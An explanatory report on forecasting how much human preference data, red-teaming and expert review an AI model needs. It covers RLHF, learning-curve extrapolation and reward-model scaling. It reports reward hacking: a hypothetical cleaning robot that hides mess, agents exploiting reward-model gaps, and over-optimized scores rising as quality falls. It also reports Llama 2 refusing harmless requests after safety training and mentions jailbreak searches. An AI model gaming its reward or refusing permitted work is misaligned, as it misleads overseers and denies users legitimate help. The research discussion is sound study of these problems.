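# Forecasting how much human feedback, red-teaming and expert review an AI model will need

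## What is a human-oversight budget, and what must a forecast of it predict?

Companies that build large AI models pay people to help train and check them. Some of these people compare two of a model's answers and record which is better. Some attack the model to find out how it fails. Others, usually professionals in some field, judge the quality of the model's longer work. A developer's human-oversight budget is the labour it sets aside for these tasks, measured in judgements, hours or money. Forecasting the budget means estimating how much labour the whole job will take, usually from a pilot, a small first round of data collection or testing.

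Developers need the estimate early because they have to book this labour in advance. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and a customer who wants people to judge mathematics or code has to fix a schedule weeks in advance. A smallish contract, around $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. The customer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes to see the model visibly improving by week four or five, when most of the contract has run. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

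### Comparing answers

A preference comparison is a record of which of two answers a judge prefers. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer says they'll be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through, a choice of one or two points to get across, and rest. Suppose the judge prefers the second. Neither answer is false, so the developer needs a person to make this judgement because an automatic checker would have no error to catch.

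One such choice teaches a model very little, and training calls for verdicts on far more answers than anyone could read. So developers put a second model in between. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. A model that already follows instructions writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers.
3. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the score.
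4. The main model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Step 3 rests on a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took over from a 1952 statistical model of paired choices. If the two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

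P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. In the example of the nervous presenter, the judge chose the sympathetic answer. If that answer starts one point behind the blunt one, the formula gives the judge's choice only a 27% chance, so the update raises the sympathetic answer's score and lowers the blunt one's.

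People take part in step 2 but not in any later step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the numbers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the recipe. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers for another set of about 33,000. The last step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. With this modest amount of human feedback, a version with 1.3 billion parameters produced answers that evaluators preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the reward model only approximates the judges, and if developers train too hard against it, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, a failure known as over-optimization.

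### Attacking models and judging expert work

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail so that developers can find and fix the failures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that in-house and outside specialists usually probe a model before release and end an exercise as soon as harmful content appears. This is a reasonable way to find something to fix, but a poor way to learn how rare a failure is. A tester who stops at the first hit knows that the failure exists but has only a vague idea of how often it happens. After several hundred attempts without a hit, a tester can start to put an upper limit on the rate.

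Automated attacks now do part of this work. OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) for its GPT-5.6 models, alongside testing by human experts and outside testers. The results of human red-teaming can also be reused to test later models. Some of the hard requests OpenAI used to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol came from human red-teamers, so a count of new red-teaming hours can understate the human work behind a test.

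Expert review is the slowest of the three per judgement. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on real professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If we assume, as a simplification, that every comparison has a right answer and each expert finds it independently with the same probability, 71% agreement implies that a single expert is right about 82% of the time, a majority of three about 92%, and a majority of five about 96%. But if experts disagree because their tastes differ, rather than because some are mistaken, extra reviewers will only measure the split more precisely.

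How often raters agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 medical-research skills for AI agents. They gave the same overall rank to only 28, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. Raters in *MKA* (2026), another test on professional tasks, judged only whether a piece of work passed or failed one written criterion at a time, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. At that level of agreement, a second rater adds almost nothing, but someone has to write the criteria first.

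### When the work can stop

A developer can stop buying comparisons when the model reaches a quality target, such as people preferring its answers to the previous version's 60% of the time. Red-teaming can stop when the testers have enough evidence that a given failure happens less often than some limit. Expert review of a piece of work can stop when another reviewer would be unlikely to overturn the verdict.

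The question "how much human feedback will this model need?" therefore can't be answered until someone names the target and then the unit. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips, so a thousand judgements took roughly an hour. A thousand GDPval judgements would take more than a thousand hours. The forecast also has to state the model's capability level, measured by a benchmark index or by the length of the tasks it completes, because a number that was right for one model may be badly wrong for its successor.

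### Where the problem came from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the problem of scarce human judgement "scalable oversight" and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and those signals reward it for hiding the mess. They asked how to make the best use of a "limited oversight budget" and suggested, among other things, training a model to predict the user's judgement from a small number of samples.

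A year later Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, did this with simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained against the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers' stated aim was to get the behaviour people preferred with as few queries as possible, which is very nearly the forecasting problem.

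Their results also show why the answer is hard to guess, since the same method's success on one task did not predict its success on another. On the simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training with the true reward. On the Atari games, the team collected 5,500 comparisons from people for each game and also tested artificial labels computed from the true score. With the artificial labels, 3,300 were enough to match or come close to ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider, but the method never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

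Human feedback cost little in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that by 2024 data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for leading models' final training runs. They base this on a rough comparison of labelling firms' revenues with reported training costs.

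### Finding the smallest n

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, put the problem in a form that carries over to human feedback. Write V(n) for the score a model reaches after training on n examples, and V* for the target. The task is to

find the smallest n at which V(n) ≥ V*

and to do it within a fixed number of rounds of collection, since every round costs time and money to set up. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) defines the same quantity for language models, as the number of labelled examples a task needs to reach a desired performance. It also points out the awkward thing about the obvious method, which is to collect a large pool of labels, train on portions of different sizes and see where the target falls. That works, but only after the developer has paid for the labels whose number was in question.

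So forecasters work from a pilot. They measure V at a few small values of n, fit a curve, and extend it to find where it reaches V*. The same curve can forecast the score V at a fixed n or the data requirement n for a fixed V*, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The forecast of n is much more sensitive to errors in the curve. Mahmood and colleagues show this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where their model needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. At 900,000 images, the curves missed the true accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points, but they missed the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. A developer who relied on the worst curve would have collected about a third too few images.

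The reason is diminishing returns. For small errors,

error in n ≈ error in V ÷ slope of the curve

and near a demanding target the slope is small. If the last 100,000 comparisons raised the score by one point, a forecast that is one point off in score is off by about 100,000 comparisons. In the worst case the curve levels out below V*. Then no n is large enough, and a forecaster who returns a number anyway has misled the buyer.

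Image labels are also an easy case because the photographs stay the same while the model trains, whereas the answers that people compare change as the model does. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the agent exploited the gap. At Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. A forecast for preference comparisons therefore has to cover when the labels will be needed as well as how many.

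### More data, or a stronger model

The discussion so far has held the model fixed and considered only the effect of more data. A developer planning next year's budget usually wants to know what a model that does not exist yet will need. If c is the model's capability level, the score becomes V(n, c). Extending a curve to more data changes only n, but extending it to a stronger model changes c, which may move the whole curve. The new model may start closer to the target, which would lower the requirement, or its remaining mistakes may be harder for people to see, which would raise it.

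The meaning of "scalable oversight" shifted in the same way. In 2016 the problem was that good judgements were expensive. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) redefined the term as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires. Under that definition a larger budget may not help, since a thousand judges who all miss the same error are no better than one, but better tools might. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions better than either the assistant or the people did alone. So n also depends on the judges and their tools, and a forecast that assumes this year's judges and tools could be too high or too low.

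Some evidence suggests that the effect of capability isn't smooth. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when to apply oversight, cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models judged stronger ones successfully in some settings but failed once the capability gap grew too large. If human judges behave similarly, a trend measured while the gap is small will be little help in predicting what happens beyond that point.

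Stronger models also produce more work to check. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin et al. argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. In that case, total review hours could rise even if the time per item stayed the same.

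A pilot on a single model can't separate these effects, however many comparisons the developer collects, because c never varies. To forecast for a stronger model, the developer needs to repeat the measurement on several models of different capability, with the same target and comparable judges, and needs some reason to think the pattern will hold for the stronger model.

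## How is a small pilot turned into an estimate of the data needed?

Researchers have been estimating how many examples a classifier needs to reach a given accuracy since at least the late 1980s, often by fitting a learning curve to a small sample. The study by Mahmood and colleagues that supplied the ImageNet example in the last section applied the idea to modern image models and simulated how much data each forecast would lead a developer to collect. With a pilot of 10,000 labels, their procedure goes like this:

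1. Cut the pilot into nested subsets of, say, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 labels, each containing the one before.
2. Train the same model separately on each subset, and score every version on a test set that stays out of training.
3. Fit a curve through the five pairs of size and score, choosing the parameters that make the squared errors smallest.
4. Find the smallest n at which the curve reaches the target V*.
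5. Collect enough labels to bring the total to n, train on everything and score the model.
6. If the score still falls short, add the new point to the other five, refit the curve and collect again, until the model reaches the target or the rounds run out.

The subsets share labels, so adding points to the curve takes more computing time but no further human work. Mahmood and colleagues usually used ten subsets or fewer, since each one requires training a model.

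Step 3 needs a formula. They tried four, with scores in percent and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ standing for the numbers the fit has to find:

- Power law: θ₁n^θ₂ + θ₃. When θ₁ and θ₂ are negative, the score climbs towards a ceiling of θ₃.
- Logarithmic: θ₁ log(n + θ₂) + θ₃. Each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points, and there is no ceiling.
- Arctan: (200/π) arctan(θ₁(π/2)n + θ₂) + θ₃. The score climbs and then levels off at 100 + θ₃.
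- Algebraic root: 100n / (1 + |θ₁n|^θ₂)^(1/θ₂) + θ₃. The score levels off at 100/|θ₁| + θ₃, and θ₂ sets how sharply the curve bends.

All four curves have diminishing returns built in, since they keep rising but by less and less. They can look much alike within the range of the pilot but separate beyond it, where there are no measurements to choose between them.

### A worked example

Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of test items after a pilot of 10,000 labels, and the developer needs 10%. If we write the power law for error, and assume for now that enough data would remove all of it, we get

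error(n) = a × n^(−b)

To halve the error, n^b has to double, so

n = 10,000 × 2^(1/b)

An exponent b of 0.30 gives a requirement of about 101,000 labels. With 0.25 it is 160,000, and with 0.20 it is 320,000.

These exponents are hard to tell apart in a pilot. All three curves pass through 20% at 10,000 labels, and at 5,000 labels they give error rates of 24.6%, 23.8% and 23.0%. With a test set of 1,000 items, an error rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is most of the 1.6-point gap between the curves that forecast the fewest and the most labels. The curves separate clearly at 1,000 labels (39.9%, 35.6% and 31.7%), but the power law tends to fail at very small sizes.

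Real pilots can be noisier still. *Train After You Measure* (2026), an experiment in sorting one person's email, used a test set of 135 messages, so a single message moved accuracy by 0.74 percentage points. Unusually, the experimenter registered the forecasts before training. One forecast was that gains would drop below a point per 100 labels between 300 and 400 labels. This held for the smaller of two models, but the larger model's curve was too incomplete to tell. Another forecast, that no trained version would score as high as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 at recognising offers or spam, failed in 7 of 36 cases.

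The example also left out the floor, which is the error that no amount of data removes because some items are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. If the floor is c, the curve becomes error(n) = c + a × n^(−b), and only the part above c shrinks. With the exponent still at 0.25 and a floor of 5%, the removable error must fall from 15 points to 5, which takes 3⁴ = 81 times the data, or 810,000 labels. With a floor of 8% the requirement is about 13 million, and with a floor of 10% the model never reaches the target.

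Floors are very hard to estimate from small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law to several separate batches of small language models, using 128 training runs for each fit. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimated floor varied widely between batches. Forecasts one order of magnitude beyond the data held up well. Only the smallest of the three forecasts in the worked example falls within that range.

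*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of a language model's training loss from its computing budget. Uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast range with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot, so the step from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about as much uncertainty as the step from 100,000 to a million. The paper recommends keeping some pilot sizes out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. A developer with five subsets can do this without collecting more data, by fitting the curve to the smallest four and measuring how far it misses the fifth.

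### Seven image tasks

Mahmood and colleagues tested the procedure on seven image tasks: three on classification, two on finding objects in a scene, and two on labelling the regions of an image. They started with 10% of each dataset (20% for one of them), treated the rest as not yet collected, and calculated how much more data each curve would have led a developer to collect. To save computing, they estimated the model's score after each round of collection from a line drawn through the results of earlier runs, instead of retraining the model. This makes the simulated results somewhat smoother than those of a real project.

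The ImageNet forecasts in the last section, which missed the true accuracy by 1 to 6 points, came from curves fitted to about half the dataset. With a 10% pilot, the typical error rose to 60 points for the algebraic root, 24 for the power law and 17 for the logarithmic curve, but was only 3 for arctan. Although arctan predicted accuracy best, its estimate of the data needed to reach the 67% target was much further off than those of the other three curves. Reaching that target takes about 900,000 images, but the arctan curve implied collecting about 4.5 million in the first round, more than three times the size of the whole ImageNet training set.

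The most accurate curve can give the worst estimate of the data needed because its accuracy is averaged over many dataset sizes, while the estimate depends on where the curve reaches the target score. Arctan also flattens early, so a demanding target probably sits just below the fitted ceiling, where a fraction of a point corresponds to millions of images.

The other three curves usually erred in the opposite direction, towards buying too little data. With a single round, they fell short on every task but one. A shortfall is easier to correct than an excess, since a developer can buy more labels but can't return surplus ones. Each further round also adds a measurement closer to the target, so the refitted curve doesn't have to extrapolate as far. After five rounds, the shortfall was usually a tenth or less.

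But a model trained on 90% of the data it needs still misses its target, so Mahmood and colleagues added a correction factor, τ, and aimed for V* + τ instead of V*. To set τ, they ran the procedure on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled images they already had in full, and raised τ until the procedure reached every target. Then they used the same τ on the other tasks. The figures below are for the power law. Each is the smallest ratio, across the targets, of data collected to data required.

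| Rounds allowed | ImageNet, uncorrected | ImageNet, corrected | Driving scenes, uncorrected | Driving scenes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 24.58 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

The correction works on ImageNet even in one round, but it overshoots more than twentyfold on the driving scenes, where the model draws a map of the road from several cameras. The one-round overshoot with the algebraic root was at least 51-fold.

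The reason is probably that τ is measured in points of performance, while the developer has to pay for labels. One-round forecasts on CIFAR10 fell far short, so correcting them took a large τ. Adding a large τ to the target requires few extra labels where the learning curve is steep, but an enormous number where it is nearly flat. A point of accuracy on small pictures also isn't equivalent to a point of overlap on a road map. With five rounds, a small τ is enough, and the developer can measure again after a bad early forecast, before spending most of the money.

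When there is time to buy data only once more, Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting eight curves and treating the highest and lowest estimates as bounds. In image classification, the bounds contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. In detecting objects in three dimensions, starting from a 10% pilot, they contained it 88% of the time but ranged from about 0.5 to 31 times the requirement. Such a range may be reliable, but it is too wide to show a developer how much to buy. Choosing an amount within it requires weighing the consequences of buying too little against those of buying too much.

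### Curves that are not smooth

Everything so far assumes that more data helps and that each addition helps less than the one before. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this assumption in *LCDB 1.1*, using learning curves from 28 standard learning algorithms on 265 tabular datasets. They measured each curve at closely spaced training-set sizes, repeated the training 25 times, and counted a curve as ill-behaved only if a statistical test rejected the assumed shape. About 14% of the curves failed, compared with about 8% in an earlier database with coarser spacing. The test's false alarm rate is at most 5%, so noise may explain some of the 14% but not all of it.

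The most common named fault, in about 7% of curves, was dipping, in which the model gets worse with more data and hasn't recovered by the end of the curve. A forecaster who fits a smooth curve to the early part will predict gains that don't happen. About 4% showed peaking, in which error falls, rises and then falls again. If a pilot ends while error is rising, more data will look harmful when it would have helped. A few curves, mainly from simple neural networks, had phase transitions, in which performance improves suddenly after a poor stretch. A pilot that stops before the improvement makes the target look out of reach.

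The faults were concentrated in certain algorithms. They appeared in 1.5% of cases for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression, 27.9% for the simple neural network and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Putting the input columns on a common scale fixed most of the neural network's problems but did little for most other algorithms. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger for curves that sometimes went the wrong way. These rates come from spreadsheet data and default training settings, so the 14% is not a reliable estimate for language models. Still, they show that a forecaster has to check for smoothness on the task at hand.

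Some apparent irregularity may come from poorly tuned training settings. Lourie and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate in language models of 4 to 34 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. These experiments varied model size and data together, but a pilot that varies only the number of labels could have the same problem. If a developer trains on a 2,000-label subset with settings that suit 10,000 labels, the model may score badly because of the settings, which would make the fitted curve too steep.

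### Text tasks and very small pilots

Results on simple text tasks look better at first sight. In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) had a model sort two sets of film reviews by sentiment, and a set of news stories and a set of encyclopedia entries by topic. They fitted curves to the model's accuracy when trained on 1% to 10% of the data, then used them to predict its accuracy with 55% to 100%. A combination of three curves was off by about 0.9 percentage points on average. In a separate test, giving the larger subsets more weight cut the error of one power-law fit by about 40%, presumably because results from larger samples are less noisy.

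But this is a forecast of the score at a given n. The score hardly changes over the second half of a dataset, so a difference of 0.9 points can correspond to a great many labels. The pilots weren't all small, either: for the encyclopedia entries, 10% came to about 39,000 labels. Chang and colleagues were unsure whether the method would work for harder tasks such as question answering.

With human labour the pilot may be only a few examples of each kind. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, found that the power law breaks down there. Plot the logarithm of error against the logarithm of n, and a power law without a floor is a straight line. On their image tasks the early part of the plot was curved and only the later part was straight, so a line fitted to the early part pointed in the wrong direction. They replaced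 it with a piecewise power law:

log(error) = θ₁ + θ₂ log(n) + θ₃ (log n)² up to a switching point N, and θ₄ + θ₅ log(n) beyond it

The two pieces have to meet at N with the same slope, which fixes θ₄ and θ₅. N is still hard to find, because a pilot of five examples per class usually ends before the straight part begins. Jain and colleagues estimated N with a second model trained on complete learning curves from other datasets. This cut the average error in predicted scores from 9.2 points to 5.8 on 16 classification datasets, and from 3.6 to 2.4 on 10 object-detection datasets.

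The better curve did not reliably give better estimates of the data needed. On a set of cassava leaf photographs, the ordinary power law estimated about 2.7 times the data actually needed, and the piecewise law about 90 times. On one set of aircraft photographs, the power law estimated about 40 times the requirement and the piecewise law about 71 times. Limiting each purchase reduced these errors. The developer buys data only up to the point where the curve's uncertainty about the score (three standard deviations) reaches five points, then retrains the model and refits the curve. With this limit and up to five rounds, the cassava figure fell to 1.5 times the requirement and the aircraft figure to 2 times. The worst remaining result was 3.7 times, for finding objects in comic-book art.

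Jain and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR10 test with a pilot of the same size as the one Mahmood and colleagues used. Their average power-law error was 0.9 points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. They warn that the two results may not be comparable, because the subsets and the training recipe differed. Even so, such a large gap on the same dataset suggests that how a team trains its models and fits the curve can matter more than which curve it chooses.

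*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* describes a method for estimating how many labels a new task will need without measuring its learning curve. The researchers label 32 examples and compute the direction in which training on each one would change the model's weights. The more these directions agree, the fewer labels the model should need, because the examples teach it similar things. The researchers choose the 32 from the tenth of the examples on which the model is least confident, because agreement there was the most informative. They then use the measured learning curves of 29 other tasks to convert agreement into a predicted curve for the new one.

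They tried this on 30 tasks with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and a maximum of 5,000 labels per task. Some tasks needed only dozens of labels and others needed thousands, and the model's accuracy before any training did not predict which. For a goal of 90% of the way from the untrained score to human level, buying all 5,000 labels at once wasted about 2,600 of them on average. Adding labels in small steps wasted none but took five extra training runs. The forecast wasted about 700 and took one extra run. The forecast did worse on two broad examination-style tests, where the model was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples. The method assumes that the model will reach the goal within 5,000 labels, and there is no way to tell from 32 examples when it won't.

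Most methods that improve on a plain fit borrow information from other tasks. Mahmood and colleagues took their correction from CIFAR10, Jain and colleagues took the switching point from other datasets, and the 32-example method needs 29 finished tasks to forecast a thirtieth. In medical statistics, the review *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also reports that extrapolating from pilot data has variable accuracy and that adding similar data from elsewhere gave better results. The overshoot on nuScenes, the driving-scene dataset in the table, shows what can happen when the other task isn't similar enough.

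### Ceilings and moving targets

Before estimating how many labels a model needs to reach a target, a forecaster would like to know whether the model can reach it at all. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) includes this check in its method for medical images. The method fits a curve with an explicit ceiling for each way of choosing which images to label, and rules out those whose ceiling is below the target.

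Their results suggest that check can be unreliable. For one method of choosing skin-lesion images, a 30% pilot gave a ceiling of 54.7%, but the model later reached 68.7%. For at least six of the other methods on the same images, the fitted ceiling was 100%, but the models finished between 73% and 76%. More data might have improved them further, but a ceiling of 100% is no use to a planner. A developer who abandons a project because its fitted ceiling is too low may lose one that would have worked.

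Machnio and colleagues also measure how much the required number of labels changes with the target. Most forecasts leave this out. On brain-tumour scans labelled in random order, the forecast for 95% accuracy was 1,800 labels. Moving the target by up to five points either way spread the forecast over a range of 7,107 labels, more than the 5,000 scans in the whole training set. On fetal ultrasound images, where the 85% target was further below the accuracy ceiling, the forecast for the best method was 435 labels and the range was 590. If regulators or managers might still raise the target, the budget should show the width of this range alongside the forecast.

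The choice of model can affect the estimate even more than the choice of target. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues, 2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray results from at most 50 positive cases. It estimated how many cases a model needs before it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one 90% of the time. For fluid around the heart, the estimate was over a million with a general-purpose image model, about 99,000 and 5,500 with two models trained on medical images, and 79 with a third. Across all 21 conditions, the estimates ranged from 8 cases to more than a million.

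Nechaev and colleagues present this as good news, because the strongest models need few labels and the early slope of a curve correlates with the final score. However, they checked their predicted scores against measured ones but did not check their predictions of how many cases would be needed. A forecast of a million positive cases from a pilot of 50 extends the curve twenty-thousandfold, so it is best read as a sign that the model is unsuitable.

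### From fixed labels to human preferences

Most of this evidence concerns tasks with fixed labels, such as identifying disease in photographs of cassava leaves, where researchers can directly measure the performance they care about. Preference comparisons have no fixed correct answers, and developers usually want to improve the model's final answers, which the labels train only indirectly. A reward model may agree with the judges more and more often while those answers improve only a little, or not at all. Experiments on preference data are needed to determine whether more comparisons keep helping.

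Research on large language models offers a partial parallel. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls along a fairly regular curve as models grow. Developers care more about performance on particular tasks, which doesn't always improve as the loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 (39%). On the rest, performance got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to use.

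Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, one group found a trend that rose and fell, while another group, whose experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices, found a clean trend. Rewriting the instructions to judges halfway through a project, or changing vendors, may be a similar change. If so, the curve from the pilot would describe a different task from the one the judges are now doing.

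*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reports forecasting benchmark accuracy directly from the computing budget. The average error was under 3 points for models with up to 6.7 times the budget of any in the fit. The researchers left out runs that scored close to chance, which removed the flat early stretch where a later jump would be hardest to foresee. So forecasts of task performance can work when the set-up stays fixed, the model has already begun to learn the task and the extrapolation is short.

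A forecast that is off by 3 percentage points may not be good enough for a budget, though. The developer who needs 10% error has a forecast of 160,000 labels. If the error at 160,000 turns out to be 13%, the developer will need about 457,000 labels, assuming the same exponent.

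## Do more preference comparisons keep improving a model?

In most experiments, more preference comparisons keep improving the model, but with steep diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of comparisons tends to improve the model about as much as the previous doubling did, or less, and on some measures the model stops improving or gets worse. Forecasts of how many comparisons are needed to reach a demanding target can still differ by millions.

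### Early results, 2020 to 2024

The first measurements come from models that are small and outdated by current standards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data made the reward models about 1.1% more accurate at predicting which summary a judge would choose, while doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8%. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so the extra 56,000 added roughly 3.3%. On the same trend, another 3.3% would have taken 448,000 more. The trend might not have continued that far, because a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters was already close to the accuracy of a single human judge.

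Predicting judges' choices is only a means to writing better summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to show that over-optimization can make those predictions misleading. They trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked people to compare the results with the summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, people's ratings fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, until it gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

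Tracing such curves in detail takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and checked how the gold model scored the results. One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, which means writing N answers to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The true gain, as scored by the gold model, followed

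gain = d(α − βd), with d = √K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms, so it is 0 for a single answer and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found α and β by fitting the curve. The gain rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls to zero at d = α/β. They chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at values up to 60,000.

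Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak gain for other sizes. They found no equally regular pattern for the number of comparisons, which is what someone would need to plan an annotation budget. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimization. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, so a pilot of 1,000 would have made the labels look almost useless. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

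Over-optimization also occurs without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the comparisons.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of that name, describes collection on a much larger scale. Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. The team trained reward models on the data as it accumulated and found that accuracy had not levelled off by the end. They inferred that more annotation would bring more improvement.

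But as the models got better, annotators more often faced two good answers and rated them nearly equal. The final helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw little or no difference. A late comparison therefore probably improved the reward model less than an early one. It also took longer to read, since the average example had nearly doubled in length. By the end of week four Meta had collected about 6% of the eventual total, and a forecast made then would have missed most of both changes.

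*Llama 2* also shows that adding a little data in a neglected area can matter even when the whole dataset is already large. The team held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and varied the safety data from none to about 100,000. As safety data increased, average safety scores rose markedly, the worst answers gradually disappeared, and helpfulness scores stayed level. However, the model more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a dessert called "Christmas Crack". The safety and helpfulness scores came from the team's own reward models, so they may overstate the improvement.

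*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reported that researchers had reached no consensus on how large a preference dataset should be. In its experiments, the benefit of more data depended on the dataset, and larger models gained less from each doubling of the data.

### A limit on what comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing rule. In a simplified setting, they prove that the gain over the starting model can be at most proportional to

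√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance that the developer allows the trained model to move from the starting one. The limit depends on whichever of log M and K is smaller.

In their setting there is a large pool of possible answers, whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable. The developer has M comparisons between pairs from the pool, and chose the pairs without knowing which answers were good. The full bound is

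gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M comes from counting answers. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons involve at most 2M, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about the other answers in the pool, so choosing one of those gives only an average answer in expectation. Even a developer who used the labels perfectly could do no better than pick the best of the 2pM answers. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above.

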